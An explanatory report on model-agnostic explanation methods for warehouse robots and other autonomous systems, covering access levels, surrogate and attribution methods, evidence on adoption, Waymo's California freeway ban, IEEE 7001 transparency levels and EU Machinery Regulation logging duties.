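# Model-agnostic explanations for robots and autonomous systems in industry

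## What it means to explain a robot without looking inside it

A model-agnostic explanation of a robot describes its behaviour without using the internal workings of its software. It draws only on the robot's inputs (sensor readings, maps, orders) and outputs (movements). Machine learning researchers first built such methods for programs that label sentences or images. Robots are harder to explain because each action changes what the robot senses next, which engineers call a closed loop.

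Suppose a mobile robot carrying goods across a warehouse halts at a doorway partly blocked by a pallet, and an operator at a screen asks why it stopped. This situation is fairly ordinary. *A Concept for Autonomous Problem-Solving in Intralogistics Scenarios* (2025) describes a transport vehicle that meets a pallet it can neither go round nor move, and has to wait for a worker to clear the path.

The pallet may leave too little room, or a faulty sensor reading may have put a nonexistent obstacle on the robot's map. Or the gap may be wide enough, but the person who installed the robot entered its dimensions in the software as larger than they are. The operator would send a worker to the door in the first case and call an engineer in the other two.

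### The parts of autonomy software

Autonomy software is the set of programs that turn a robot's sensor readings and goals into actions, whether hand-written, trained on data or both. Nav2, an open-source navigation system built on the widely used Robot Operating System (ROS), divides this work in a typical way. Its *Navigation Concepts* explains the division for newcomers. The table follows it and adds the learned policy, which can replace some or all of the other parts.

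| Part | Takes in | Puts out |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Readings from laser scanners, cameras and other sensors | A costmap: a grid whose cells are free, occupied, unknown, or costly because they lie near an obstacle |
| Global planner | A costmap of the whole area, the robot's position, the goal | A route to the goal |
| Local planner | The route, a costmap of the immediate surroundings, the robot's outline and current speed | A short path and a speed command, renewed continually |
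| Controller | The speed command | Signals to the motors |
| Learned policy | Camera or other sensor data, sometimes with a worded instruction | Movements |

The names vary. Nav2 uses "controller" for what older ROS software called the local planner. Other engineers use the word for the program one level down, which receives commanded speeds and drives the vehicle accordingly, as in *Real-World Application of Various Trajectory Planning Algorithms on MIT RACECAR* (2021). The table uses the second sense.

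At the doorway, the global planner had probably fixed its route before the pallet arrived, so the local planner has to deal with the pallet. If the local planner finds no way through, Nav2 can start recovery behaviours, such as clearing the costmap in case its obstacles are false, backing the robot up or turning it on the spot. If these fail, it can send the operator a message. A halt that looks like a single event to the operator may therefore involve several programs in turn.

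The choice of this doorway over another one has its own arithmetic. Macenski, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *From the Desks of ROS Maintainers*, give the rule by which one of Nav2's global planners prices a step from one cell to the next:

$$\text{cost} = d\left(1 + w\,\frac{c}{c_{\max}}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the distance, $c$ the cost stored in the cell, $c_{\max}$ the highest cost a cell can have, and $w$ a weight that the installer can set. If $w$ is 2, a metre through cells at half the maximum cost counts as two metres, so the planner will take a clear detour only if it is less than twice as long as the route through those cells. The pallet affects $c$, but the robot's route to the doorway also depended on $w$, which nobody standing there can see.

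A learned policy may have no intermediate steps to inspect. A vision-language-action model, for example, is a neural network that maps camera images and a worded instruction directly to robot movements, without necessarily producing a costmap or a route. In *HEXAR*, Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026) count understandable signals, such as the planned path, among the advantages of software built from separate modules. They also point out that users do not ask about modules. Someone who does not know the robot's architecture asks why it failed to go to the kitchen, and is unlikely to ask why its position estimate failed.

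### Kinds of explanation

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, argued for treating the system as a black box that people can observe or query only through its inputs and outputs. A model-specific method needs access to the system's inner workings, such as the weights of a neural network or the branch of a planner's code that ran. Molnar's textbook chapter *Methods Overview* breaks the model-agnostic procedure into four steps: sample some data, change something in it, collect the system's outputs for the changed data, and aggregate the results. In the doorway example, this would mean taking the costmap from the moment the robot halted, erasing the pallet, running the planner on the altered map and comparing the two paths.

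Every method of this sort adds an explanation to software that already exists. The alternative is a design that people can read from the start, such as a short decision tree, where the path through the tree explains the output. Such designs can perform worse. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) judges that readable control programs extracted from trained neural networks typically give up the performance for which engineers chose a network. A robot can also combine readable and opaque parts. Nav2 arranges its tasks in a behaviour tree, a branching plan that people can read, while the planners that the tree calls may be opaque. An operator with access to that tree could look up which recovery behaviour ran at the doorway without using a black-box method.

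Explanations also differ in scope. "The pallet left no path" explains one decision, while "The robot halts at any gap narrower than 90 centimetres" describes part of the robot's policy, the rule by which it picks an action in each situation. The person who lays out the warehouse would prefer the second explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues doubt that global explanations of complex models often succeed, since they tend to be either unreadable or too simple to be right, whereas a simple explanation can be accurate close to a single case. They concede that local explanations may be inconsistent with one another, because a flexible model can use the same input differently depending on its other inputs. Explaining many individual halts therefore does not explain the whole policy.

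A robot's decisions are harder to explain because they depend on one another. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* puts the rate at hundreds of decisions per second and objects that explaining each one alone misses the chain that connects them. The *ROS Navigation Tuning Guide* (2017) describes an example in which a robot that approaches a door at a different angle from last time may get stuck and give up. The robot halts because of a turn it made some seconds earlier, and the costmap at the moment of the halt does not show that turn.

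### Three levels of access

What an explainer can establish depends on how much access the supplier permits. Recorded logs require the least access. *Autonomous mobile robot operations logistics* (2026), for example, provides a public dataset of jobs, dispatch events and robot states, divided into nine work shifts. From logs like these, an analyst can see when the robot halted, which job it was on and what it did on earlier trips through the same door. The analyst cannot tell what the robot would have done without the pallet, unless the logs include a comparable moment without one. If pallets stand in the doorway only at the change of shift, when other robots also crowd the corridor, the analyst cannot separate the two causes from the log alone.

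An explainer that may query the robot's software can do more, because it can feed in altered inputs and observe the outputs. Halilović and Krivić (2024) did this in *Towards Fast Visual Explanations of Local Path Planning with LIME and GAN*, in a setting much like the warehouse example. Their wheeled TIAGo robot had a route through a laboratory doorway, which was clear in one case and blocked by a chair in another. In a third case, a bin blocked one of two openings. They divided the local costmap into obstacles, erased some of them, reran the local planner on each altered map, and measured how far the resulting path strayed from the route. For the blocked doorway, the explanation singled out the chair, without which the robot would have followed its route. In the bin case, both nearby obstacles pushed the robot off its route, but the bin had the stronger effect.

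Two conditions limit the result. First, the planner had to be deterministic, giving the same output whenever it received the same input. Halilović and Krivić excluded planners that work by sampling because a difference between two of their paths could be due to chance. Second, they treated only the local planner as the black box and took the costmap as given. An explanation of the planner alone can identify a chair but can't show that the chair was a false reading, since that error would have happened before the planner received its input. To catch it, the explainer would have to alter the raw sensor data and query perception and planning together.

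A query also covers only one instant. Whether the robot would have got through the door depends on the next ten seconds, in which every movement changes the next costmap, so the explainer must be allowed to rerun the whole task, usually in simulation. *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel, 2019), a seminar report on machines that join software to physical processes, lists how to reproduce an observed failure among the questions engineers need to answer. This is hard at a doorway because the software rebuilds the local costmap repeatedly as the robot enters, slightly differently each time, according to the *ROS Navigation Tuning Guide*. If the robot passes in one rerun without the pallet, that is therefore weak evidence that the pallet caused the halt, and the explainer needs many runs with the pallet and many without it. The simulator also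 has to resemble the warehouse, and good behaviour in simulation does not guarantee good behaviour outside it. Love and colleagues note that when a robot must find an object, end-to-end learned systems may do well in simulation while modular ones do better in real settings.

### Three families of method

A surrogate model is a simpler model trained to imitate the robot's behaviour, so that people can read it instead of the robot. Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues (2023) showed in *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour* that logs can be enough to train one, using robot boats that ran software from the firm SeeByte.

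Feature attribution scores each input by how much it contributed to an output. One way to get these scores is perturbation, which means changing an input to see how the output changes. This requires query access. The best-known techniques are LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), and Shapley values, which are based on a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players.

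A counterfactual explanation describes what would have happened under different conditions, such as that the robot would have driven through if the pallet had stood half a metre to the left. A contrastive explanation describes why one thing happened rather than another. *Explaining Path Plan Optimality*, by Brandão, Coles and Magazzeni, addresses why a planner prefers one path to the path a user expected. Querying the system is enough to answer a question about a single output, but a question about how the trip would have ended requires rerunning the trip.

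### Why buyers and suppliers want independence from the model

Warehouse firms often buy robots whose code they are not allowed to read. The supplier can keep the code secret and still release logs or offer a query interface. Anyone who agrees with Gavriilidis and colleagues that opacity slows adoption has a reason to ask for at least one of these.

Software updates are a second reason to use model-agnostic explanations. Macenski and colleagues report that Nav2 gains new algorithms and behaviours every quarter, and *The Marathon 2* (2020), which introduced the system, describes components that users can exchange while it runs. An explainer that reads the internals of one planner may fail when another replaces it. Ribeiro and colleagues made the same point about machine learning in general, arguing that a model-agnostic method lets the owner switch models and keep the form of explanation that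 users have learned to read. A surrogate model must still be retrained after an update, because it describes how the robot behaved with the old software.

A method that works from inputs and outputs is also useful for mixed fleets. If robots from three makers use the same doorway, the operator can compare their halts in the same terms. This argument is weaker when the robots share a framework. Macenski and colleagues describe Nav2 planners for round, car-like and legged robots that weigh path length against risk in the same way, so that a varied fleet plans consistently. A model-specific explainer written for that framework could serve all of them.

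Ribeiro and colleagues also name cases where their approach is the wrong choice. Law or ethics may require an exact explanation, which an approximation from outside the model cannot provide. There is also little reason to use an opaque model when a readable one with a few well-chosen inputs is just as accurate.

### What people still have to choose

No method can identify a cause that nobody recorded. Love and colleagues built an add-on that uses a robot's existing logs and interfaces without changing its software, and they acknowledge that the quality and detail of this information limit the explanations. They recommend continuously logging key events in sensing, movement and decision-making, including events whose use nobody foresees. Gavriilidis and colleagues attribute errors in their surrogate to an internal state that was probably missing from their data. A fluent interface can hide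 missing data. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* that a language model without the relevant logs may make up a plausible answer unrelated to what the robot did.

The person designing an explanation method also chooses which factors it can use. Halilović and Krivić explained paths in terms of obstacles, so their method can only identify obstacles as causes. If a robot fails to get through the warehouse door because the installer entered its long, narrow outline as a wide circle, a method that only removes obstacles will identify the pallet as the cause every time. In a sense this is correct, since the robot would have gone through without the pallet. But to find the wrong setting, the explainer would have to vary the robot's outline.

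Whether an explanation works also depends on who is asking. Greenyer and colleagues describe a car navigation system that routes the driver off the motorway and back on at the next junction because of an accident. The log of traffic messages fully explains the detour to an engineer, but most drivers would not understand it and need only a symbol on the map.

Someone must also decide how far back in time an explanation should go. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) describes a service robot that takes the long way round a building because someone called Fred told it to the week before. An explanation based only on the current trip would miss Fred's instruction. The same paper suggests that it may be better to give users an explanation they are likely to accept than the true one, provided it is plausible enough in the situations where people are likely to observe the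 robot. That may be enough for a visitor in a corridor, but the operator at the doorway needs the true explanation, because a false one could lead them to send a worker to move a pallet when the fault is in the settings.

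## Judging whether lack of transparency holds back industrial adoption

Researchers who build explanation methods for robots often justify them by arguing that firms hesitate to deploy robots whose actions nobody can explain. In their view, staff cannot diagnose such a robot's faults, assessors cannot vouch for its safety, and managers cannot settle who is responsible for damage. They argue that explanations would remove this hesitation.

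In *The ORCA Hub* (2018), Hastie, Lohan and colleagues describe a publicly funded British project to inspect and repair offshore energy platforms with remotely supervised robots. They expected that showing operators what the robots were doing, and why, would build trust and increase adoption. *Explainable reasoning for remote autonomous agents*, a thesis on robots for work such as pipeline inspection, also treats trust and situation awareness (an operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next) as critical for wider adoption.

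Neither work measured adoption. The first announced a research programme. The second tested how well simplified models imitated the autonomy software, which styles of explanation users preferred and which most improved situation awareness. An operator may understand a robot better without the firm changing its buying plans. Hastie and colleagues also report that energy firms wanted robots because they expected the oil price to stay below $50 a barrel, dismantling old platforms was expensive, and graduates preferred not to work in dangerous, remote places. Such pressures can lead a firm to deploy a robot that it does not understand.

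### What goes wrong without an explanation

Opacity causes different problems at different stages of a robot's working life, starting with commissioning, when engineers set up and debug the robot. In the doorway example, where the robot's outline is too large, the engineers see only that the robot refuses gaps. They have to change settings one at a time and rerun the trip, and they may clean the sensors or widen the door before anyone checks the outline. This expense can recur whenever the work changes. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) found repeated complaints in the industrial literature that frequent product changes drive up the cost of reprogramming.

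Once robots are at work, an operator may have to watch several on one screen. Without some explanation of what each is doing, the operator can't tell a robot that is waiting for good reason from one that is stuck, and will intervene too often or too late. But explanations also take up attention, so Hastie and colleagues planned to adjust the amount of information to the operator's mental workload. Experiments, discussed later, are needed to show whether explanations improve operators' performance.

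After a fault, staff mainly want to get the robot moving again. If they guess the cause wrongly and restart the robot, it halts again. A shallow explanation, such as "Obstacle in the doorway, 40 centimetres from the left post", is enough for someone who can go and look.

To certify a robot, an assessor has to judge how it will behave in situations that have not happened yet. Explanations of single halts do not cover these situations, so the assessor needs either a description of the robot's whole policy or a safeguard that works whatever the software does. Without either, the assessor has only test runs and cannot know how far the good results extend beyond them.

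An accident inquiry, by contrast, concerns a single past event. If no record shows what the robot sensed and decided, the supplier can blame the installer's settings, the installer can blame the sensors, and the firm cannot tell whether the rest of its fleet will do the same thing. The next section covers the legal duties that follow.

The claim that lack of transparency hinders firms is therefore strongest for debugging and accident investigations. It is weaker for everyday recovery, where looking at the doorway may be enough, and for safety, where a firm can often buy protection that works without explanations.

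### What the 2026 readiness survey found

The survey by Kube and colleagues, two of whom work at the automation maker Siemens, is the broadest attempt here to compare explainability with the other things industry wants. It covers robotic foundation models, which are networks trained on broad data so that engineers can adapt them to many tasks or robots with little extra work. Vision-language-action models are one kind. The survey concerns models that can control robot arms, so its results apply only loosely to warehouse vehicles.

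Kube and colleagues first searched five databases for work on industrial robots published from 2015 to July 2025. A language model picked out 296 relevant works from 892, and the researchers read the 125 with the highest relevance scores. They grouped the demands they found into 11 themes, one of which is explainability and trust, and turned the themes into 149 yes-or-no criteria. Fourteen criteria cover explainability and trust, including whether the system logs the reasons for critical decisions so that people can audit them, and whether it explains detected errors and the recovery it tried.

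The language model GPT-5.1 then judged the published papers on 324 robot models, one paper and one criterion at a time, making 48,276 judgements in total. It was instructed to answer "no" wherever the evidence was unclear. To check the method, an expert rated three of the robot models by hand and agreed with GPT-5.1 in 96.6% of 447 cases. However, the expert had accepted only 31 criteria, so always answering "no" would have produced 93% agreement. GPT-5.1 missed seven of those 31 and wrongly accepted eight others. Kube and colleagues therefore treat the scores as cautious lower bounds and put more weight on broad patterns than on single judgements.

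The highest-scoring model, Gemini Robotics 1.5, met 12% of the criteria. The table shows how the 324 models did on some of the themes.

| Theme | Models meeting at least one criterion | Average share of the theme's criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and compliance | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| Real-time performance | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| Interaction and collaboration with people | 5.2% | 0.7% |
| Cost-effectiveness and integration | 7.1% | 0.8% |
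| Robustness and reliability | 17.2% | 1.6% |
| Explainability and trust | 21.9% | 1.7% |
| Adaptability and flexibility | 75.6% | 8.9% |

Explainability does badly, but safety, speed, cost and integration do worse. Kube and colleagues list the first four themes in the table as the gaps that most need closing, and leave out explainability. A factory that rejected such a model would have several reasons besides its opacity.

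Even the explainability score makes the models look more explainable than they are. About 71 models met at least one of the 14 criteria, but none met more than three. Sixty-three met the same criterion, which covers explanation during benchmarking and evaluation, such as a picture of what the network focuses on. This helps researchers compare models but does little for an operator whose robot has stopped.

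These scores cover only what published papers document, so they don't record any firm's decision to buy or refuse a robot. Kube and colleagues base the link between explainability and adoption on the literature they reviewed, citing nine works. Among these, Alt and colleagues argue that explanations with a suitable user interface are key to the uptake of AI in industry. Andres and colleagues attribute the limited use of AI perception in risky settings to the difficulty of understanding and trusting its outputs. Other works treat an appropriate level of trust as a condition for success when people work beside robots.

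One of the nine suggests a problem other than lack of transparency. Weiss and colleagues tried out robot teaching in a working factory, and Kube and colleagues conclude from those observations that limited sensing and flexibility can lower trust and the feeling of safety. If workers distrust a robot because it senses too little, an accurate explanation of that limit will not improve its sensing.

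### What authors assert, what managers say and what firms do

So far, the evidence that lack of transparency holds back industrial adoption is mostly assertion, and similar assertions are made about other barriers. Researchers cited in the survey also describe high system cost as a barrier to advanced autonomy, and complain that integrators lack shared standards for fitting research components into industrial systems. Kube and colleagues call their 11 themes interdependent and do not rank them. Skills are not a separate theme, but appear within others as a wish to depend less on expert programmers.

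A questionnaire asking managers to rank lack of transparency against cost, integration, skills and reliability as barriers to adoption would provide better evidence. Neither the survey nor the two works on offshore robots contains such a ranking, so they give no basis for calling lack of transparency the main barrier or for giving it any other rank.

A ranking would also need careful wording. A manager who ticks "lack of skills" may mean that nobody on site can work out why the robot stops, which is partly a transparency problem, while one who ticks "lack of transparency" may be annoyed that the robot stops at all. A useful questionnaire would ask separately how often the robot fails and how long staff take to find out why. It would also have to go to firms that considered robots and decided against them, since firms that bought one overcame whatever held them back.

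Warehouses already buy robots with closed code, which counts against the strong claim that lack of transparency prevents adoption. Kube and colleagues describe growing use of collaborative robots, which are arms light and slow enough to work near people, and attribute it to quick set-up, easy redeployment and suitability for small batches. Opacity did not stop these purchases, but it may have stopped others or led firms to buy fewer robots than they could have used. Neither effect would be visible in a count of robots sold.

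The claim that explanations increase adoption, the last step in the argument, has the least evidence. None of the works above tested it directly by offering the same robot to similar firms, with and without explanations, and comparing how many they bought and kept. Explanations could even reduce adoption. If an explanation reveals that the robot regularly detects obstacles that do not exist, a careful buyer will rightly become more hesitant.

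### Adopting robots on results and safeguards

A firm can also rely on two substitutes for understanding the software. The first is a safety device that works independently of it. Traditional industrial robots are fast and strong, so firms typically keep them apart from people. A fence protects workers whatever the reason for the arm's movement. On a vehicle, a laser scanner wired to cut the motor power can also protect people, and the assessor then has to understand only the scanner and its wiring, which are much simpler than a neural network.

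This protection can make robots less useful. Kube and colleagues review literature reporting that overcautious safety stops reduce efficiency. A collaborative robot also loses much of its purpose behind a fence. A scanner can make the vehicle safe but still leave it stranded at the doorway several times a day. The reason it stopped then still matters, because the stops waste working time.

The second substitute is a record of outcomes. A firm may accept a robot because it completes 999 trips out of 1,000, in the way that it accepts a driver without studying the driver's brain. The difficulty is that rare events need a great deal of experience. If serious accidents happen independently at a steady rate $\lambda$ per hour, the probability of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible:

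$$\lambda \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

If ten robots each work 4,000 hours in a year without an accident, $T = 40{,}000$. The firm can conclude with 95% confidence only that accidents happen less often than about once in 13,000 hours, or up to three times a year for this fleet. That gives little reassurance if an accident could crush someone's foot. A supplier can pool the hours of many customers, but only if their warehouses are similar and the software stays the same.

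### Waymo's freeway ban

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has the kind of safety record that a small fleet lacks. It gives more than half a million rides a week, as Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. By the company's own count, its cars drove over 270 million miles through June 2026 with 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. A separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering roughly 50 million miles, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. The service reached its present size even though these figures don't explain any individual manoeuvre.

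Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. It first restricted freeway service in May 2026, when it paused rides nationwide after incidents in construction zones. It took corrective action and gradually resumed the rides from late July. On November 5, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic.

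California's Department of Motor Vehicles responded on November 11 by removing freeways from Waymo's permit, as Potter describes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The department called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". The order covers only California, but Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere while continuing to carry passengers on city streets.

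According to Waymo, the November incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so a regulator who watched only crash statistics would have seen no problem. The overall crash rate also combines different types of road, so a good rate can hide a weakness on freeways. Waymo offered freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions about today's cars from miles that earlier versions drove.

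The department's stated reason for the ban was the cars' conduct, so the ban does not prove that regulators want explanations. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes the department's objection to "recurring incursions" into construction zones, which continued despite the corrective actions. To return to the freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. In principle, it could do so with enough successful trials, without explaining why a car entered a construction zone.

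Explanation is useful earlier, when engineers look for a repair. A car that enters a closure may have failed to detect the barriers, detected them but misidentified which lane they closed, or relied on a map that showed the lane as open. Each fault needs a different correction. The incidents recurred after the first round of corrections, which could equally mean that the diagnosis was wrong or that it was right but the repair was incomplete. Waymo can inspect the software because it develops it, but a warehouse firm often cannot inspect the software of a robot it has bought.

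Reimer thinks that people accept a technology more readily when they understand its limitations, and that driverless-car companies would earn more trust by being open about theirs, including their use of remote staff to help cars in difficulty. This is an expert's opinion, not backed by adoption figures. Nor would this openness require companies to explain each decision a car makes. They could simply state that the cars handle construction zones badly.

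### Telling missing explanation from missing reliability

A firm that already has robots can start from a month of records. For every halt, staff note what the cause turned out to be, whether the robot was right to stop, how long they took to find the cause and how long they took to put it right. If there are $n$ halts, and the average times for finding and repairing are $t_f$ and $t_r$, the lost time is:

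$$L = n\,(t_f + t_r)$$

An explanation mainly shortens $t_f$, the time staff spend finding the cause of a halt. Suppose a robot halts 60 times a month for 12 minutes each time, a total of 12 hours. Explanations could save at most nine hours if staff spend nine minutes of each halt looking for the cause, but only two hours if they spend two minutes. In the second case, reducing the other ten hours would require fewer halts or quicker repairs.

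The note on whether the robot was right is equally important because it helps distinguish a lack of explanation from a lack of reliability. A robot that stops for real obstacles without telling staff why needs to explain itself better. If it stops at open doors because it detects pallets that aren't there, it is unreliable, however clearly it reports them. The two problems overlap when an explanation exposes a cause that staff can remove permanently, such as a wrongly entered outline, because $n$ then falls as well.

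A firm that is still deciding has no such records, but its managers can answer two questions. Would they deploy the robot if it failed as often as it does in trials but always gave the true reason? Would they deploy it if it failed rarely enough but never gave a reason? If they answer yes only to the first, they lack explanations. If they answer yes only to the second, the money should go into better sensors, better settings or a different robot. If they answer yes to both, either improvement will do and they can choose the cheaper. If they answer no to both, they need both improvements, or the obstacle is something else, such as the price.

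## Finding out who must be told what in law, standards and accident inquiries

Operators, certifiers and accident investigators need different information about the same robot. IEEE 7001-2021, a voluntary standard from the engineers' association IEEE, grades a robot's transparency separately for each audience. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) explained the standard's structure while it was still a draft. The paper defines transparency as passing on honest information about the causes of a behaviour, in a form the recipient can use. The information may come from the robot or from its designers, so a manual counts. The definition excludes false explanations, however plausible, and so rules out the earlier suggestion of giving users whatever account they are likely to accept.

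### Levels of transparency in IEEE 7001

The standard covers five groups: users, the general public (including bystanders), safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0 to 5. An assessor decides only whether the property that a level demands is present or absent. The working group set level 1 at what a well-designed system of the time already offered or could easily add, and some higher levels depended on unfinished research. Winfield and colleagues give these shortened definitions for robots:

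| Level | For users | For accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident, for playback |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and signals to the motors |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | A log in an open or industry-standard format that also covers high-level decisions |
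| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if...?" | The reasons for those decisions, also in the log |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

The investigators' levels are cumulative, so a robot at level 3 must also meet levels 1 and 2. The users' levels are independent, and a supplier may offer the simulation instead of the manual.

The other three scales are less about explaining individual actions. Bystanders should be able to recognise the robot as a machine and, at the next level, learn what data it collects. Certifiers start with documents on how the manufacturer tested the robot. At higher levels they may need its source code and, if it learns, details of its training data. A supplier that hides its code from customers might therefore still have to show it to a certifier. Lawyers and expert witnesses look for evidence about the company, such as an ethical risk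 assessment.

A robot complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for just one group, and a user manual is enough to reach that level. Winfield and colleagues therefore think it is misleading to say only that a robot complies, and they want suppliers to state the level for each group.

A firm can also use the scales to specify a robot before building it. In a hypothetical example from Winfield and colleagues, a company designing a vacuum cleaner for hospitals requires a log of its high-level decisions but not of the reasons for them, because the cleaner will have few behaviours and will not learn. The designers have to justify the levels they leave out as well as those they choose.

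### Assessing the doorway robot

Suppose the warehouse robot comes with a printed manual and displays "No valid path" on the operator's screen when it halts. It stores time-stamped laser scans, operator commands and motor signals, along with a list of the recovery behaviours it tried, all in the supplier's own file format.

For the operator, this robot reaches level 1 because of the manual. Level 1 is a better verdict than level 3 because the message on the screen is the same whichever fault or obstacle stopped the robot, and transparency under the standard means information about causes. A lenient assessor might still accept the message as an answer to "why did you just do that?" and award level 3.

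The robot reaches level 2 for accident investigators. Someone can replay the laser scans to see the surroundings, and the log has the three kinds of data that level 2 requires. The log also includes some high-level decisions, the recovery behaviours, but the robot does not reach level 3 because the supplier's log format is private. Winfield and colleagues noted in 2021 that no standard log format yet existed for robots in general. Because the levels are cumulative, a robot whose supplier recorded the reason for every decision in a private format would still reach only level 2.

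If the firm adds a model-agnostic explainer like the one Halilović and Krivić built, the operator can ask why the robot halted and get an answer that names the pallet, so the user level rises to 3. If the operator can also pose hypothetical cases, it rises to 4. The investigator's level remains 2, because level 4 requires the robot to log its reasons when it acts. Winfield and colleagues note that logging these reasons requires access to processes inside the control software, which the robot's ordinary interface does not normally expose. A method that works only from inputs and outputs can therefore bring a robot to the highest defined level for users but not for investigators.

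The shortened definitions also omit the robot's settings, which matter at this doorway. A log of sensor inputs, commands and motor signals could satisfy level 2 without containing the wrongly entered outline. A firm writing a purchase specification should ask for the settings explicitly.

### What users want to ask

Winfield and colleagues admit that the working group sometimes found it hard to foresee what people would want transparency for. To find out, Wachowiak and colleagues showed 100 people recruited online a selection from 15 short videos and seven written reports of robots doing housework, and asked which questions they would want the robot to be able to answer. The resulting dataset has 1,893 questions in 12 categories.

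The largest category, at 21.4%, covers details of what the robot did, such as which objects it used. Questions about its abilities make up 12.6%, and questions about how well the task went 10.7%. Questions beginning with "why" come fourth at 9.8%. "Why" and "what if" questions together make up about one in seven. A robot with the functions for user levels 3 and 4 would therefore still face many other questions, and answering most of those requires a record of the task or a list of what the robot can do.

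Participants also rated how important it was that a robot could answer each question. Questions about possible problems, including what the robot would do if something went wrong, scored highest at 4.01 out of 5, although they made up only 6.1% of all questions. "Why" questions scored 3.58, the second lowest. The gap is modest, and every category scored above 3.5, but the ratings suggest that designers who build only a "why" function are starting with questions users consider less important.

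Experience also affected what people asked. Among people with little experience of robots, 23.3% of the questions were about details of the task, compared with 15.7% among more experienced people, who asked more about difficult situations and how the robot made decisions. Whether people read about the task or watched a video of it made a larger difference. Details accounted for 36% of the questions about written reports but only 16% of those about videos, since viewers had already seen what happened. A warehouse operator who returns to a screen and finds a stopped robot hasn't seen what happened, and so is closer to someone reading a report.

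None of these robots worked in a warehouse, and only four participants had ever programmed a robot. Operators who see the same robot halt every day would probably ask less about its abilities and more about unusual behaviour. Wachowiak and colleagues raise this possibility because their participants saw each robot do a task only once.

### What EU machinery law requires from January 2027

Suppliers must follow IEEE 7001 only if a contract or a law requires it. From 20 January 2027, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will bind every manufacturer that sells machinery in the EU. Its safety requirements are in Annex III.

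Section 1.1.6 of the annex comes closest to a duty to explain. Where relevant, manufacturers must adapt a machine to communicate its planned actions to operators comprehensibly, "such as what it is going to do and why". "Operators" include the people who install, maintain, clean or repair the machine, so the engineer who enters the robot's outline also counts as an operator.

The duty covers only machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. Neither the Regulation's main definitions nor those in the annex explain "self-evolving". A robot that keeps learning in the warehouse clearly fits, while a planner with fixed rules probably does not. It is unclear whether the duty covers a network that the supplier trained once and then froze.

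The section also concerns planned actions. A robot that says "I am turning left to avoid the pallet" would meet the requirement, but the section does not require it to explain why it halted ten minutes ago. The section is part of a list of ergonomic principles for reducing operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress, and applies only where the hazard it addresses exists. If the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet a requirement fully, the manufacturer must come as close as possible.

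Section 1.2.1 deals with records and sets two periods:

- For all machines, the control system must enable a log of data about interventions, and of the versions of safety software that anyone uploads after the machine goes on the market or into service. The log must cover five years from the upload.
- For machines with self-evolving behaviour and varying autonomy, the control system must also enable the recording of data on safety-related decision-making by software-based safety systems. The Machinery Regulation requires a machine to retain these data for one year after collecting them.

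Both records exist "exclusively" to show that the machine conforms with the annex if a national authority makes a reasoned request. The section gives no right of access to the operator, an injured worker or the firm that owns the robot. The decision data may also be gone if an inquiry begins 13 months after an accident.

At the doorway, the second record might not exist. The local planner that rejects the gap handles ordinary navigation, while a separate scanner protects people. If that scanner follows fixed rules, the machine has no self-evolving safety system whose decisions it must record. Section 1.1.9 may be more useful here because it requires the machine to collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration, so there should be a trace if someone changed the outline after installation.

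### The 2026 amendment and the dispute over workers' protection

Until this summer, AI that performs a safety function in a machine was due to fall under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, exempted machinery from direct application of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The European Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into Annex III through delegated acts, detailed rules that it adopts under powers given by Parliament and the member states. These must apply by 2 August 2028.

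The new requirements have to reflect the AI Act's rules, including those on automatic logging, information for the firms that use a system, human oversight and reporting serious incidents. Until standards for AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can follow those written for the AI Act, and authorities will presume that their high-risk AI meets the corresponding requirements of Annex III.

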